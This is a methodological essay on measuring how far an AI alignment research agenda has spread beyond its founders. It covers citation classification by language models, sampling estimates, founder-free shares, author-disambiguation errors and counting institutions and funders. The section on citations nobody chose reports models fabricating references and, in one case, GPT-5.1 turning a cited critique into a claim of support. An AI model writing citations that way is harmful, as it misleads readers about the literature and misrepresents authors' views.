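The search engine Semantic Scholar labels some citations "highly influential", using a machine-learning model whose inputs include how often a paper cites the work and the text around each citation. The label helps in deciding which papers to read first. But because it is a judgement of influence, a paper that ran the agenda's method as a minor baseline may well not get it.

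The older classifiers are now mainly of historical interest. Jurgens and colleagues released the ACL-ARC dataset in 2018, which sorts citations into six classes. Cohan and colleagues released SciCite in 2019, with about 11,000 citations but only three classes: background, method and comparison of results. Researchers usually report an F1 score, which combines precision and recall and is 100 for a perfect classifier. According to Koloveas and colleagues, Jurgens's classifier scored 53 on ACL-ARC, and the best specialised systems later reached 76.5 there and 89.5 on SciCite. They also tested twelve open language models of up to 27 billion parameters. The best scored about 62 on ACL-ARC and 80 on SciCite with prompting alone, and 68 and 87 after further training on the task.

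These scores provide little evidence of performance on the classes that matter most for uptake. SciCite has no class for extension or criticism. ACL-ARC has one for extension, but *Leveraging GANs for citation intent classification* (2025) counts only 72 examples among 1,941 citations, so a test set of 139 citations would contain about five.

Newer evaluations suggest that language models have most trouble deciding whether a citation is only a passing mention. Liu and colleagues' main model, Gemini 3 Flash, agreed with the majority view of three human annotators on 73% of 90 sentences (a kappa of 0.60). A second model agreed with the first on 72.6% of about 58,000 sentences. In 92% of the disagreements, only one of the two models had labeled the sentence "mentioning". Liu and colleagues could tolerate this because their conclusions rest on the difference between support and contrast, but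 a study of uptake depends on separating passing mentions from other citations.

Al Kalbani and colleagues ran the test closest to the one needed here, giving three AI tools the full text of the 102 weather articles and asking what role the term played in each. The last two columns of the table apply each tool's error rates to the invented example of 40 engaged papers and 360 passing mentions.

| Tool | Substantial articles recognised | Passing mentions recognised | Papers it would call engaged (invented example) | Share of those that are engaged |
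|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex (GPT-5.6 Sol) | 18 of 18 | 18 of 84 | 323 | 12% |
| NotebookLM (Gemini 3.5) | 18 of 18 | 19 of 84 | 319 | 13% |
| Claude Code (Claude Opus 5) | 18 of 18 | 50 of 84 | 186 | 22% |

None of the tools missed a substantial article, but all three misclassified many mentions as discussions. Even the best would report more than four times as many engaged papers as there are. The test covered one meteorology topic and was scored against one review team's judgement, and a different prompt might have done better. Still, the models were strong ones from the summer of 2026, and they had the full text.

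Trišović and colleagues had far fewer errors of this kind. Their model mistook a background citation for use or customisation in about 4.6% of cases, probably because they asked about concrete facts, such as whether the authors had altered a model's weights, while the role of a term in an article is a matter of degree. That is a good reason to phrase the coding scheme's tests for a model as questions about what the authors did.

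A small error rate per sentence can become a large one per paper, because a single false positive is enough to make a paper count. If the errors are independent, a paper with *n* background citations has a 1 − 0.954ⁿ chance of being wrongly counted. This is 4.6% for one citation, 21% for five and 46% for thirteen. Without a correction, Trišović and colleagues would have overestimated adoption by 22% and customisation, which is rarer, by 124%.

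Models are therefore best at filtering out obvious passing mentions. In the invented example, Claude Code's error rates would leave 186 papers to read instead of 400, without losing any engaged papers. Claude Code found all 18 engaged papers in testing, but its true recall could be as low as 82%, so it would be wise to read some of the rejected papers too. It also helps to ask for a quotation and page number with each verdict, because a person can check a quotation much faster than an article. All the quotations that Codex and Claude Code gave were word for word.

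### Estimating the number from a sample

When too many papers cite an agenda for anyone to read them all, a random sample gives an estimate. Suppose the measurer in the invented example reads 100 of the 400 citing papers and finds that 10 are engaged. The best estimate is 10% of 400, or 40 papers. The 95% Wilson interval, which works better than the textbook formula when a share is small, is

(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*),

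where *p* is the share in the sample, *n* the sample size and *z* is 1.96. With *p* = 0.10 and *n* = 100 this becomes (0.1192 ± 0.0619) / 1.0384, or 5.5% to 17.4%. The agenda therefore has between about 22 and 70 engaged papers.

The textbook formula, *p* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), would give 4.1% to 15.9%. It fails when the sample contains no engaged papers, because it then gives an interval of zero width, which would mean that none exist in the full set. The Wilson interval for 0 out of 100 runs up to 3.7%, so there could still be up to 14 engaged papers among the 400.

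The interval of 22 to 70 is slightly too wide because the sample includes a quarter of the 400 citing papers. Replacing the sample size *n* with *n*(*N* − 1)/(*N* − *n*), where *N* is the number of citing papers, narrows the interval to about 24 to 65. Reading 200 papers and finding 20 engaged would narrow it to about 30 to 53.

The formula accounts only for random sampling error. A coder who wrongly accepts 5% of passing mentions would add four or five papers to the ten, and the estimate would rise from 40 to nearly 60. The sample also has to be random. Search engines tend to put highly cited papers first, so the first hundred results will not be typical of the rest.

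Reading a hundred papers by hand gives a better estimate of how many are engaged than having a language model label all 400 and correcting for its errors. If the model labels a share *q* of the papers as engaged, and has recall *r* and false-positive rate *f*, the true share is (*q* − *f*)/(*r* − *f*). With Claude Code's figures, *q* would be 46.4% and *f* 40.5%, and the formula correctly gives 10%, or 40 papers. But Al Kalbani and colleagues measured *f* on only 84 articles, and its 95% interval runs from about 31% to 51%. Across that interval, the formula gives anywhere from 0 to 91 engaged papers.

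A sample is enough to estimate the number of engaged papers, but not to identify them all. The later measures need the papers themselves, with their authors and institutions, and ten papers would be too few for most of these measures. For an agenda with a few hundred citations, it is worth going through the whole list.

### Use without citation

Citation counts also miss hidden citations. One cause is what Merton called "obliteration by incorporation," in which an idea becomes so familiar that people may no longer know where it came from. Economists, for example, can use a Nash equilibrium without citing Nash, a case K. W. McCain has studied.

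In *The citation impact outside references*, Marx and Cardona compared formal citations of pioneering scientists with informal ones, where a paper gives the name but no reference. The informal ones were often many times more common, especially for scientists who had become household names. Few papers had both, so authors were using the name in place of the reference. Marx and Cardona chose famous pioneers, so a young agenda should lose far fewer formal citations this way.

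The undercount from uncited use doesn't cancel out the overcount from passing mentions, because the two tend to come at different times. Passing mentions pile up while an agenda is fashionable, and uncited use grows once it is established. Citations of a very successful agenda could therefore fall while more people use its methods. For example, reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model using people's judgements of its answers, has become so standard that a paper can name the technique without citing anyone for it.

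The remedy is to apply the same coding scheme to papers that a full-text search finds but a citation search misses. The coder deletes the name of the idea instead of the citation and asks whether anything else in the paper would have to change. If the idea has become a standard tool, its users may have no interest in the research programme it came from, so it makes sense to report their papers separately. The invented example has no such papers.

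### Citations that nobody chose

Authors now use language models to write parts of their papers, and the models sometimes produce references to works that do not exist. *HalluCitation Matters* (Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2026) found nearly 300 papers with at least one such reference at three language-processing conferences in 2024 and 2025, half of them at the most recent, EMNLP 2025. *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (2026) analyses a scan of 4,841 NeurIPS papers from 2025 by GPTZero, which makes AI-detection tools. The scan found 100 fabricated references in 53 papers, about 1% of those scanned. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026) reports 30 fabricated references in 14 papers on computing education. The number at one conference rose from 3 in 2025 to 17 in 2026.

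Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) estimate in *LLM hallucinations in the wild* that 78.8% of these references get past arXiv's moderators, who do not systematically check reference lists.

Only about one paper in a hundred contains fabricated references, so they will rarely change a citation count much. They could do more harm to a coauthorship graph. One reference in *Testing Our Foundations* gives the title of a real paper but credits it to prominent researchers who did not write it and who wrote nothing together that year. A database that included this reference would link people who may never have worked together. Author lists should therefore come from the papers themselves, not from other papers' bibliographies.

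Real references that a model picked are probably a bigger problem for measuring uptake than fabricated ones. Zhao and colleagues found that papers with fabricated references also tended to cite more productive and more cited authors in their genuine references than comparable papers did. Liu and colleagues removed citation sentences from published papers and had six language models fill the gaps. The models chose works with 1.3 to 4.5 times as many citations as the works originally cited. A well-known founding paper can therefore gain citations from people who have never read it.

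The models also softened disagreement. Between 11% and 17% of their sentences expressed contrast, compared with 19% of the human-written ones. In one case, the human authors cited evidence that language models fail at a practical form of reasoning about other minds. In the same place, GPT-5.1 cited a different paper and wrote that such abilities can emerge. If authors leave sentences like that in their papers, some criticism of an agenda will look like support for it.

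Liu and colleagues gave the models only the surrounding text and no way to look anything up, and several of the models were old by 2026. Tools that can search do better. In the five literature searches that Al Kalbani and colleagues scored, every article that a tool listed was real, though some had the wrong title. Better tools will reduce fabricated references, but they also make it easier to cite real papers without reading them.

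## The share of papers without a founding author

Once the corpus contains only engaged papers, the simplest measure of uptake is the founder-free share. If *F* of *N* engaged papers have at least one founding author, then

founder-free share = (*N* − *F*) / *N*.

A paper belongs to *F* if its author list includes a founder, even one who did little of the work. The measure therefore tends to overstate the founders' role, which is the safer error in a test of independence. Papers by founders' former colleagues lead to the opposite error, because they count as founder-free unless a founder is also an author.

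| Year (invented data) | Engaged papers | Founder-free papers | Founder-free share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 0 | 0% |
| 2 | 8 | 2 | 25% |
| 3 | 12 | 6 | 50% |
| 4 | 16 | 12 | 75% |
| Total | 40 | 20 | 50% |

### Reading the yearly shares

Outsiders wrote none of the papers in year 1 and three quarters of them in year 4, but the total of 50% doesn't show this increase. The total would be the same if the four years were reversed, with outsiders taking up the agenda at once and then dropping it.

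A report of the yearly shares should include the number of papers without a founding author, because the share also rises when founders write fewer papers. Suppose outsiders had written six papers in year 4, as they did in year 3, and the founders had cut their output from six papers to two. The share would still have reached 75%, or six papers out of eight, with no growth in outside work.

In the example, outside papers rose from 6 to 12, but the founders' papers also fell from 6 to 4. If the founders had still written 6, the share in year 4 would have been 12 out of 18, or 67%. So about 17 points of that year's 25-point rise come from the growth in outside work, and the other 8 come from the founders' lower output. The share can also stay flat while outside work grows. If the founders had written 12 papers in year 4, it would have stayed at 50%.

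Reclassifying one paper changes the share by 25 percentage points in year 1 and by about 6 in year 4. For an agenda's first year or two, the counts are more informative than the percentages.

### Who counts as a founder

The easiest way to identify the founders is to count everyone named on the first paper, because anyone can check the list. This works well for a paper with two or three names. A list of twenty probably includes people who ran one experiment or built a dataset and then moved on. If one of them takes up the agenda at another institution five years later, her papers will count as the founders' work, and the share will be too low. The rule can also miss someone who set out the idea in an earlier forum post but did not sign the paper.

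Counting only a few core people as founders avoids including minor contributors, but someone has to decide who belongs to the core. In biomedicine, author order helps. In *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, a study of what happens to a field when a leading scientist dies, Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019) linked scientists to a field only through papers that listed them last, the place life scientists reserve for the head of the laboratory. Alignment research has no convention that reliable, and mathematicians usually list authors alphabetically. The longer the author list, the more the choice depends on judgement, and leaving out a real founder makes the share too high. A statement of who contributed what, if the paper includes one, is better evidence than the order of names.

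A third option is to count everyone at the founding laboratory as a founding author. This includes students who publish without their supervisor, and it suits a university group of ten much better than a company with hundreds of researchers, most of whom have nothing to do with the agenda. It also relies on affiliation data, which contain errors. If the first paper's authors came from five institutions, a literal reading of this definition would make all five founding laboratories.

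Whoever does the measuring should list the founders, with a reason for each, before counting any papers. I would use only the few core founders for the main result, then report a second result that also counts the first paper's other authors and members of the founders' laboratory. Readers can then see how much the share depends on who counts as a founder.

In the invented example, the share is 50% whether the founders are the three people or all 24 authors at laboratory A, assuming that nobody from A appears on another laboratory's papers. The results agree because every paper from A has at least one of the three as an author. If students at A had instead written eight of its twenty papers without any of the three, those eight would count as papers without a founding author under the first definition but not the second. The share would then be 70% with three founders and still 50% with the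 whole laboratory.

### What random authorship would give

A share of 50% is hard to interpret without knowing what share to expect if the founders were no more active than anyone else. A null model provides that figure. It is a randomised version of the data that shows what a measure would read if the pattern of interest were absent. The simplest one here keeps the 60 authors and draws four of them at random for each paper. There are 487,635 ways to choose four people from 60, and 395,010 ways to choose them from the 57 who are not founders. The expected founder-free share is therefore

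C(57, 4) / C(60, 4) = 395,010 / 487,635 = 81%.

Under the model, about 32 of 40 papers would have no founding author. The example has 20, and a count that low would occur only about once in 100,000 tries. A simpler calculation gives a similar result. Forty papers with four authors each have 160 author slots, or about 2.7 for each of the 60 people. Any three people would typically appear on seven or eight papers, but the three founders appear on twenty, so the work is clearly concentrated on them.

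The model leaves out several factors that make this concentration less surprising. One is that the sixty people were probably not all working on the agenda in year 1. If only ten were, including the three founders, random teams of four would have no founder 17% of the time. The model is more realistic by year 4, when the 12 papers without a founder are close to the 13 it predicts. Most of the concentration therefore comes from the early years, when few other people had heard of the agenda.

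The model also gives everyone the same chance of writing a paper, but by Price's estimate, about eight of the sixty authors would account for half the papers. Authorship is still more concentrated than that if three founders sign half the papers, but the difference is less striking than the one between 50% and 81%.

The size of the teams matters too. With *n* authors per paper, the expected share is

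(60 − *n*)(59 − *n*)(58 − *n*) / (60 × 59 × 58),

which is 95% for papers with one author and 57% for papers with ten. Long author lists on later papers therefore lower the founder-free share even if the founders are no more active than anyone else.

People mostly write with colleagues in their own laboratory, so a second model picks one laboratory for each paper, with a probability proportional to how many authors the laboratory has, and then draws four of them.

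| Who counts as a founder (invented data) | Observed share | Expected with four authors from all 60 | Expected with four authors from one laboratory |
|---|---|---|---|
| The three founders | 50% | 81% | 83% |
| All 24 authors at A | 50% | 12% | 60% |

For the three founders, the two models give nearly the same result. For the whole laboratory, the simple model is badly misleading. It predicts that only 12% of papers will have no author from A, because four people drawn from everywhere nearly always include someone from A, so the observed 50% looks like remarkable independence. The laboratory model predicts 60%, or 24 papers. The actual 20 is within the range of ordinary chance, so A publishes about as much as expected for its size. A is unusual in that nobody there publishes on the agenda without a founder.

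With real data, a computer can shuffle author names among the papers while keeping each paper's year and number of authors. The shuffle should not also keep the number of papers each person wrote, because the founders' large output is part of what the comparison is meant to detect.

### Mistaken identities

Errors in author names can make the founder-free share too high or too low. If a database splits a founder's papers between two author profiles and the measurer knows of only one, the papers in the other will look founder-free, which raises the share. Merging a founder with somebody of the same name lowers it, because that person's papers will count as the founder's.

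OpenAlex, a free index of research papers used in many studies of science, makes both kinds of error. *OpenAlex* (2025), a review of the database, found the Nobel laureate Claudia Goldin's publications split across three profiles, even though OpenAlex offers her name as a sample search. *Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons Among AI Subfields* (2026) found a single profile, under the name Xiaohong Chen, with 19,030 publications.

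Estimates of how often this happens vary widely. Porter (2026), in *What It Costs to Trust a Source*, compared OpenAlex with the publication records that 30 research institutions keep for their own staff. OpenAlex had split 35.1% of the matched researchers between two or more profiles. To detect merging, Porter used ORCID, a registry in which researchers maintain their own list of publications under a personal identifier. Among researchers whose ORCID list exactly matched their profile in another index, Dimensions, OpenAlex credited 39.2% with more papers than the other two did.

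Porter works for the company that owns Dimensions, and Dimensions did better than OpenAlex on all his tests. The 39.2% may also be too high because Dimensions uses ORCID lists to build its profiles. A paper missing from one may therefore be missing from both, and OpenAlex may be right to include it. The 137,947 OpenAlex profiles that each span more than 40 institutions are harder to explain without assuming errors in OpenAlex.

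Zhao and Chen (2025), in *Accuracy Assessment of OpenAlex and Clarivate Scholar ID with an LLM-Assisted Benchmark*, found much less splitting. Of 900 scholars in China, 87 had more than one OpenAlex profile and 72 had none. For 900 in the United States, the figures were 54 and 108. The samples probably explain much of the difference from Porter's result. Zhao and Chen looked only at papers published in leading journals from 2019 to 2023 on which the scholar was the corresponding author, and a scholar with fewer papers has fewer chances to be split. Their reference lists also came from language-model agents, which make mistakes.

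Merging may be less common among machine-learning researchers than Porter's figure suggests. *Persistence Paradox in Dynamic Science* (2025) reports a manual check of 100 people who had published at the conferences ICML or NeurIPS between 2003 and 2012. For 96 of them, every paper in the OpenAlex profile was certainly their own. Merging may be more common now, because more Chinese researchers publish at these conferences and Chinese names are often hard to tell apart in Roman letters. The check also could not detect papers missing from a profile. *S2AND* (2021) reports that Semantic Scholar's author profiles had an F1 score of 78.4, while a new method reached 90. Semantic Scholar's current profiles may be better.

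Recent papers seem to be at particular risk. Porter looked at about 190,000 papers that Dimensions had added to reliable profiles in the year to September 2026. OpenAlex gave only 79% of them to the same person and put most of the rest in new profiles. In the invented example, the founders sign four papers in year 4. If one of those papers went into a new profile and no other founder had signed it, the share would rise from 75% to 81%, which would look like further spread. Porter's figures are for journal articles, so the rates may differ for the preprints that make up much of an alignment agenda.

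An ORCID list can help catch these errors, but it has to be compared title by title. The tool described in *Where Do Your Citations Come From?* does this automatically. A test on the author's own record found 13 works each in OpenAlex and ORCID, but three of the OpenAlex works were not on the ORCID list. OpenAlex had mixed in papers by someone with a similar name, and comparing only the totals would have missed this.

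Many researchers have no ORCID identifier or rarely update the list of papers on their ORCID record, so a paper missing from the list is only a reason to look more closely. In a collection of transport research, *Beyond coauthorship* (2026) found identifiers for only 55.7% of author–paper pairs. It also found 164 suspected cases in which OpenAlex had attached the wrong identifier to a researcher's name.

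Reading the author lists is the best method for a corpus of forty papers. Looking for three names in forty lists takes a few minutes, and checking a founder's website will usually settle doubtful cases. Confusing two outsiders with each other doesn't change the founder-free share, which depends only on recognising the founders, but it can distort the later measures. For a corpus of several hundred papers, the measurer can search for every known profile and spelling of each founder's name, then check by hand the papers that match on name alone.

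### When a founder leaves

While the founders are active, it is hard to know how much the other authors depend on them. A founder's departure gives some evidence, because the others must then continue without that founder or stop.

Azoulay and colleagues studied departures caused by death. They identified 452 eminent life scientists who died between 1975 and 2003 while still active in research, at an average age of 61. For each paper on which one of these scientists was last author in the five years before death, they collected the related papers listed by PubMed, an index of biomedical research. PubMed's matching is based on subject terms, titles and abstracts, not on authorship or citations. Each set of related papers formed a small subfield. There were 3,076 subfields, with about 76 papers each by the year of the scientist's death.

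Azoulay and colleagues compared these subfields with 31,142 others built the same way around eminent scientists who were still alive. The starting papers for each comparison came from the same journal and year and had similar numbers of authors and citations, and the two scientists were within five years of each other in age. They then measured how output changed after a death, relative to the change in the matched subfields. They left out papers the scientists had written or co-written, so the loss of a dead scientist's own papers could not affect the result.

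After a scientist died, papers by their former coauthors fell by 20.7%, while papers by everyone else rose by 8.6%. Coauthors had written only about 11% of the papers, so total output rose by an estimated 5.2%, though the estimate is also consistent with no change. Most of the growth came from people who had previously published little or nothing in the subfield. The number of papers by non-coauthors that ranked in the top 1% by citations rose by about 38%.

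The study also measured the fraction of a subfield's papers that had the eminent scientist as an author, which is almost the reverse of the founder-free share. Where this fraction was above the median, outside papers rose by 13% after the scientist's death, compared with 6.5% where it was below. The difference is within the margin of error, but it fits the interpretation that a dominant figure discourages outsiders from entering. Formal power does not seem to explain this, since only three of the 452 scientists had sat on government grant panels in their last five years and only three had edited journals. If the interpretation is right, a low founder-free share may mean that some interested outsiders are staying away because the founders are there.

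An alignment agenda could be tested in a similar way when a founder moves on to other work. The number of founder-free papers is a better measure than their share, because the share rises automatically when the founders stop publishing. Papers by the founder's former coauthors are worth counting separately, since in biomedicine their output and that of other researchers moved in opposite directions. The test also needs a comparison, such as similar agendas whose founders stayed, and enough time for the founder's remaining papers to come out. *Perish and publish*, a study of biomedical authors, shows that papers can keep appearing under a person's name for a year or two after death.

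The analogy is weakest on what counts as continuing the work. Azoulay and colleagues defined a subfield by its topic. Papers that cited nothing else in the subfield rose by about 14% and accounted for nearly all the growth, while papers that cited earlier work in it did not increase. The newcomers were bringing ideas from elsewhere to the same problems. Many papers like theirs would not count as engaged with an alignment agenda, because they would neither use nor discuss its methods. The number of engaged papers could therefore fall after a founder leaves, even if more people work on the problem the agenda was meant to solve.

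Founders also leave agendas, and their departures are harder to interpret than deaths. A founder may leave after losing confidence in the main idea or finding a better one, and the same news may discourage everyone else. If fewer papers then appear, it is difficult to tell whether the agenda depended on its founder or had stopped looking promising. A founder who changes jobs can also keep advising people for years.

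Most agendas are too small for an effect of the size found in biomedicine to matter much or be detected. In year 3 of the invented example, the founders and the outsiders each write six papers. If all the founders left, an 8.6% rise in outside work would replace only about half a paper of the six lost. The rise would also be undetectable, because a count of about twelve papers a year can easily vary by three or four by chance. Azoulay and colleagues also warn against applying their findings to fields with very small teams, such as pure mathematics, or very large ones, such as particle physics. Alignment research includes both theorists who work alone and company papers with dozens of authors.

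For a single agenda, only a large change after a founder leaves is likely to be informative. If, three years later, people who never wrote with the founder were still publishing a dozen papers a year that engaged with the agenda, that would be stronger evidence of independent uptake than a high share of papers without a founding author while the founder was active.

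## Counting institutions and research groups

In the invented example, the founder-free share would be 50% whether the twenty outside papers came from one laboratory or from five. Counting the institutions named on the papers, which are A to F in the example, can help tell these cases apart, but the count can overstate or understate how far the agenda has spread. If a student from a seventh university spends a summer at A and co-authors one paper, the count rises from six to seven, even if nobody else at her university has heard of the agenda. A large university may have one group in computer science and another in philosophy that both work on the agenda and have never met, but they add only one to the count.

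### Dividing the credit for one paper

A paper with authors from several institutions can add to the count in several ways. Suppose four of a paper's six authors, including the first author, are from university P, one is from Q, and the last author runs a laboratory at R.

| Rule (invented paper) | P | Q | R | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full counting | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Fractional counting by institution | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1 |
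| Fractional counting by author | 4/6 | 1/6 | 1/6 | 1 |
| First author's institution only | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Senior author's institution only | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

*Mathematical reflections on modified fractional counting* (2025) separates whether an institution participated in a paper from how much it contributed, which depends on how many of the authors work there. Full counting measures participation. It suits a university that wants a list of everything its staff worked on, but it exaggerates spread, because one paper with authors from twenty institutions adds twenty to the total. *Field-normalized citation impact indicators and the choice of an appropriate counting method* (2015) prefers fractional counting for many purposes, partly because full counting favours collaborative work.

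Counting by lead institution comes closest to showing who decided to do the work, which is what a study of uptake needs to know. But the first author and the senior author may work in different places, and an alphabetical author list identifies neither. The corresponding author's institution could be used instead, but databases have often misidentified that author. OpenAlex's *A big improvement to our corresponding-author data* reports that precision on a hand-checked sample rose from 0.60 to 0.92 after a repair, which means about 40% of the earlier assignments in that sample were wrong.

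The invented example uses lead institutions. With real papers, the measurer can assign a lead by hand when a contribution statement makes clear who led the work. Fractional counting by author is a sensible default for the rest, since it doesn't require guessing who was in charge.

### The effective number of institutions

Six institutions with one dominant laboratory are less of a spread than six that publish equally. The effective number of institutions takes this into account. If *s*₁, *s*₂ and so on are the institutions' shares of the engaged papers, then

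effective number = 1 / (*s*₁² + *s*₂² + …).

The sum of squared shares is the probability that two papers drawn at random, with replacement, come from the same institution. Economists use the same sum to measure market concentration. If *n* institutions have equal shares, the effective number is *n*, and any inequality lowers it.

In the example, the shares are .50, .20, .10, .10, .05 and .05. Their squares add up to .315, so the effective number of institutions is 3.17, compared with 6 named. The visiting student now makes very little difference. If she is one of four authors on one of A's papers, fractional counting gives her university a quarter of a paper, which raises the effective number to 3.24.

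The table below adds the years in which each institution published.

| Lead institution (invented data) | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 6 | 6 | 4 | 20 |
| B | 0 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 8 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| D | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| E | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| F | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Named institutions | 1 | 2 | 5 | 6 | 6 |
| Effective number | 1.0 | 1.6 | 3.0 | 5.3 | 3.2 |

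By year 4 the work is spread almost evenly over the six institutions. The effective number for the whole period is lower because A wrote most of the early papers. Like the founder-free share, the effective number rises when the founders publish less. If A had still published six papers in year 4, that year's effective number would have been 4.8. The effective number can't be high in an agenda's first years, when there are few papers, because four papers cannot come from more than four institutions.

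The result does not depend on which institution holds which share. It would still be 3.2 if B had written half the papers and A, the founders' laboratory, a fifth, although the founders would then matter much less. It is therefore worth recalculating the number without A. B to F have .40, .20, .20, .10 and .10 of the outside papers, which makes 3.8 effective institutions out of 5. Even this calculation does not reflect that B is closer to the founders than D is, because B's leader used to write with them.

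### Counting groups

A research group is usually a better unit to count than an institution, because its members choose problems together. Author lists show roughly who belongs to which group, since members of a group repeatedly write papers together. But one joint paper can make two otherwise unconnected groups look like one, so in a small corpus it helps to check laboratory websites as well.

Groups D, E and F have no coauthorship tie to the founders. They have 16 of the 60 authors and wrote 20% of the papers, well below the 50% of papers that have no founder as an author. B and C wrote the other twelve founder-free papers, and how much those count towards independence depends on the two groups' coauthorship distance from the founders.

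It also matters whether a group comes back to the agenda. A single paper may be a student's project that ended when the student graduated, and two papers in one year may be parts of the same project. A group that publishes in different years has probably decided that the agenda is worth more of its time. Of the three unconnected groups, D and E have published in more than one year. F has not, but both of its papers came out in year 4, so it is too new to judge.

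### Finding out where authors work

These counts depend on affiliations, which the databases often lack for preprints. Affiliation is an optional field in arXiv's own records (Afif, 2017). For journal articles, databases get many affiliations from Crossref, an agency where publishers register their papers. arXiv registers its preprints with a different agency, DataCite. Van Eck and Waltman found in *Crossref as a source of open bibliographic metadata for preprints* that most preprint servers that do use Crossref send it few affiliations or none.

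COMET (2026), a project to improve open research metadata, now provides a better source of affiliations for arXiv papers. It converted the PDFs of about 2.8 million papers to text and used a small language model to extract each author's affiliation. It matched 75.8% of 12.1 million author–affiliation pairs to the Research Organization Registry (ROR), an open list that gives each research organisation a permanent identifier. The dataset covers papers up to December 2025 and keeps the original wording of unmatched affiliations, so a person can still read them.

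The unmatched quarter may well contain more than its share of alignment research. OpenAlex's *When affiliation errors become a research security problem* acknowledges that matching is especially unreliable for companies, and for small institutes with short names or no ROR record, and many alignment organisations are small nonprofits. Independent researchers can also be matched to the wrong institution. Jeppsson (2026), in *Example of affiliation anomaly (Oldham council)*, noticed that OpenAlex had linked affiliations beginning with "Independent" to the council of an English town, so a count based on those records could wrongly include the council among the institutions that had taken up the agenda.

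#### Gaps in OpenAlex

*Comparison of OpenAlex and Scopus coverage of German institutions' publications* (Lovakov and Sterligov, 2026) compared the two databases for 200 institutions. It used 630 journals for which both held about the same number of papers, so that differences would mostly reflect affiliations. OpenAlex had 6.8% fewer links between institutions and papers than Scopus. The ranking of institutions by output was nearly identical (a correlation of 0.993), which is reassuring for a comparison of large universities, but one missing link would halve the output of a group with two papers. The gaps also varied by journal. OpenAlex lacked 53% of the links in *Physics Letters B*, one of several physics journals that publish papers by very large teams and had many missing links. Restricting the study to journals with similar paper counts excluded the worst cases, including the *Journal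 of Machine Learning Research*, for which OpenAlex had 91 publications from 2020 to 2025 and Scopus had 2,022.

Coverage can also change quickly. *Decreasing affiliation metadata coverage in OpenAlex* (Jahn, 2025) examined over 13 million articles from major publishers. In the September 2025 version of the database, 95% of the articles published in 2023 had institution data, compared with 61% of those from 2025. In the November release, the figures fell to 84% and 54%. According to OpenAlex's *Q2 2026 Town Hall* (2026), a later repair restored institution identifiers for about 20 million works. Counts taken a few months apart can therefore differ even if no new work has appeared, which is another reason to record the date of the search.

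Missing institution links can make an agenda look more confined than it is, especially if the outsiders work in countries that the database covers badly. *Beyond openness* (2025) found that only 44% of Chinese journal articles in OpenAlex had a linked institution, although 68% had some affiliation text. Wrong links have the opposite effect because they add institutions that had no part in the work. The review *OpenAlex* cites a check of one French engineering school, which found that 24% of the documents credited to it belonged to other institutions.

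All these studies cover journals or mixed collections, so their error rates may not hold for preprints. For a set of forty papers, the measurer can avoid the problem by copying affiliations from the title pages.

#### Moves, double affiliations and parent organisations

Even with clean data, the number of institutions can rise without anyone new joining the agenda. This happens when a founder moves from A to another university, or when a student leaves A and publishes from her new job. One remedy is to count a new institution only when an engaged paper from it has an author who has never worked at A. The measurer should take career histories from CVs or earlier papers, because OpenAlex profiles can be wrong. The *OpenAlex* review reports eight false past institutions in the profile of one of its two authors and eleven in the profile of the other.

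If an author has two affiliations, each can get half of her share. This is crude, since a professor may do all her alignment work at a company where she spends one day a week, but it keeps the total for each paper at one.

Organisations also contain other organisations. ROR records these links as parent, child or "related", and an OpenAlex search for a parent includes its children but not its related organisations. Lovakov and Sterligov cite a German biodiversity centre whose papers could count towards a university's output in Scopus but not in OpenAlex, because ROR lists the centre as related. In Scopus, the main profile of Ludwig Maximilian University in Munich has 202,000 documents, and including its child profiles raises the total to 239,000.

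For a study of uptake, the best level at which to count institutions is usually the lowest one with its own research leader, such as a laboratory or a department. In the invented example, if C and D were departments of one university, recording them under the university would lower the effective number from 3.2 to 3.0 and hide that D has no tie to the founders.

### Fellowships and borrowed mentors

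In alignment research, an affiliation can be correct and still mislead readers about who directed the work. Fellowship programmes such as MATS (ML Alignment & Theory Scholars) pair newcomers with mentors who work elsewhere. A doctoral student might spend a few months on a question that a colleague of the founders chose, under that colleague's supervision, then publish under her own university's name. The paper would seem to come from a new institution, although the founders' circle directed the work. Mentoring of this kind may partly explain why universities looked so central in one institutional network of 200 AI safety papers.

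If the mentor is an author, the coauthorship graph will show the connection. If not, the acknowledgements often will, or a footnote saying that the authors did the work during a fellowship. Several programmes also publish lists of the papers they contributed to. If a paper names only the programme, the programme's mentor list for the right year shows who might have supervised it. The measurer can then classify the person who directed each founder-free paper as a founder, a founder's colleague or former coauthor, unconnected to the founders, or unknown.

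Suppose both of E's papers in the invented example came from fellowships and list a mentor at A in the acknowledgments but not as an author. E would still have no coauthorship tie to the founders, but its work would not be independent. Only D and F would then be unconnected groups, and only D would have published in more than one year.

A fellowship does not count against a paper's independence if the mentor has no connection to the founders. Some fellows list the programme as their affiliation, which would make ten teams with ten unrelated mentors look like one very productive institution. The count should therefore assign each paper to its mentor's group.

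Thanking a founder in the acknowledgements for comments on a draft shows only contact, since even a hostile critic may do it out of courtesy. Thanking a founder for supervision or for suggesting the project is evidence that the founder directed the work. The absence of such thanks is weak evidence of independence, because authors can leave people out. With only eight papers from unconnected groups, it would be reasonable to email the authors and ask who proposed the research question.

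### Shared funders

Groups with different mentors may still depend on the same funder. If one grant-maker pays for the work at most of the institutions and then loses interest, much of the research could stop at once. The grant-maker may also have chosen those groups, perhaps on the founders' advice, because they wanted to work on the agenda.

The effective number can also be calculated for funders. If one foundation pays for the work at A, B, C and D in the invented example, while E and F each have their own funder, the foundation's share of the papers is .90 and the other two funders have .05 each. The effective number of funders is then 1 / .815, or 1.2. The six institutions, whose effective number is 3.2, would be relying on little more than one source of money. When a paper has several funders, the simplest rule is to split it equally between them, though this ignores the size of the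 grants.

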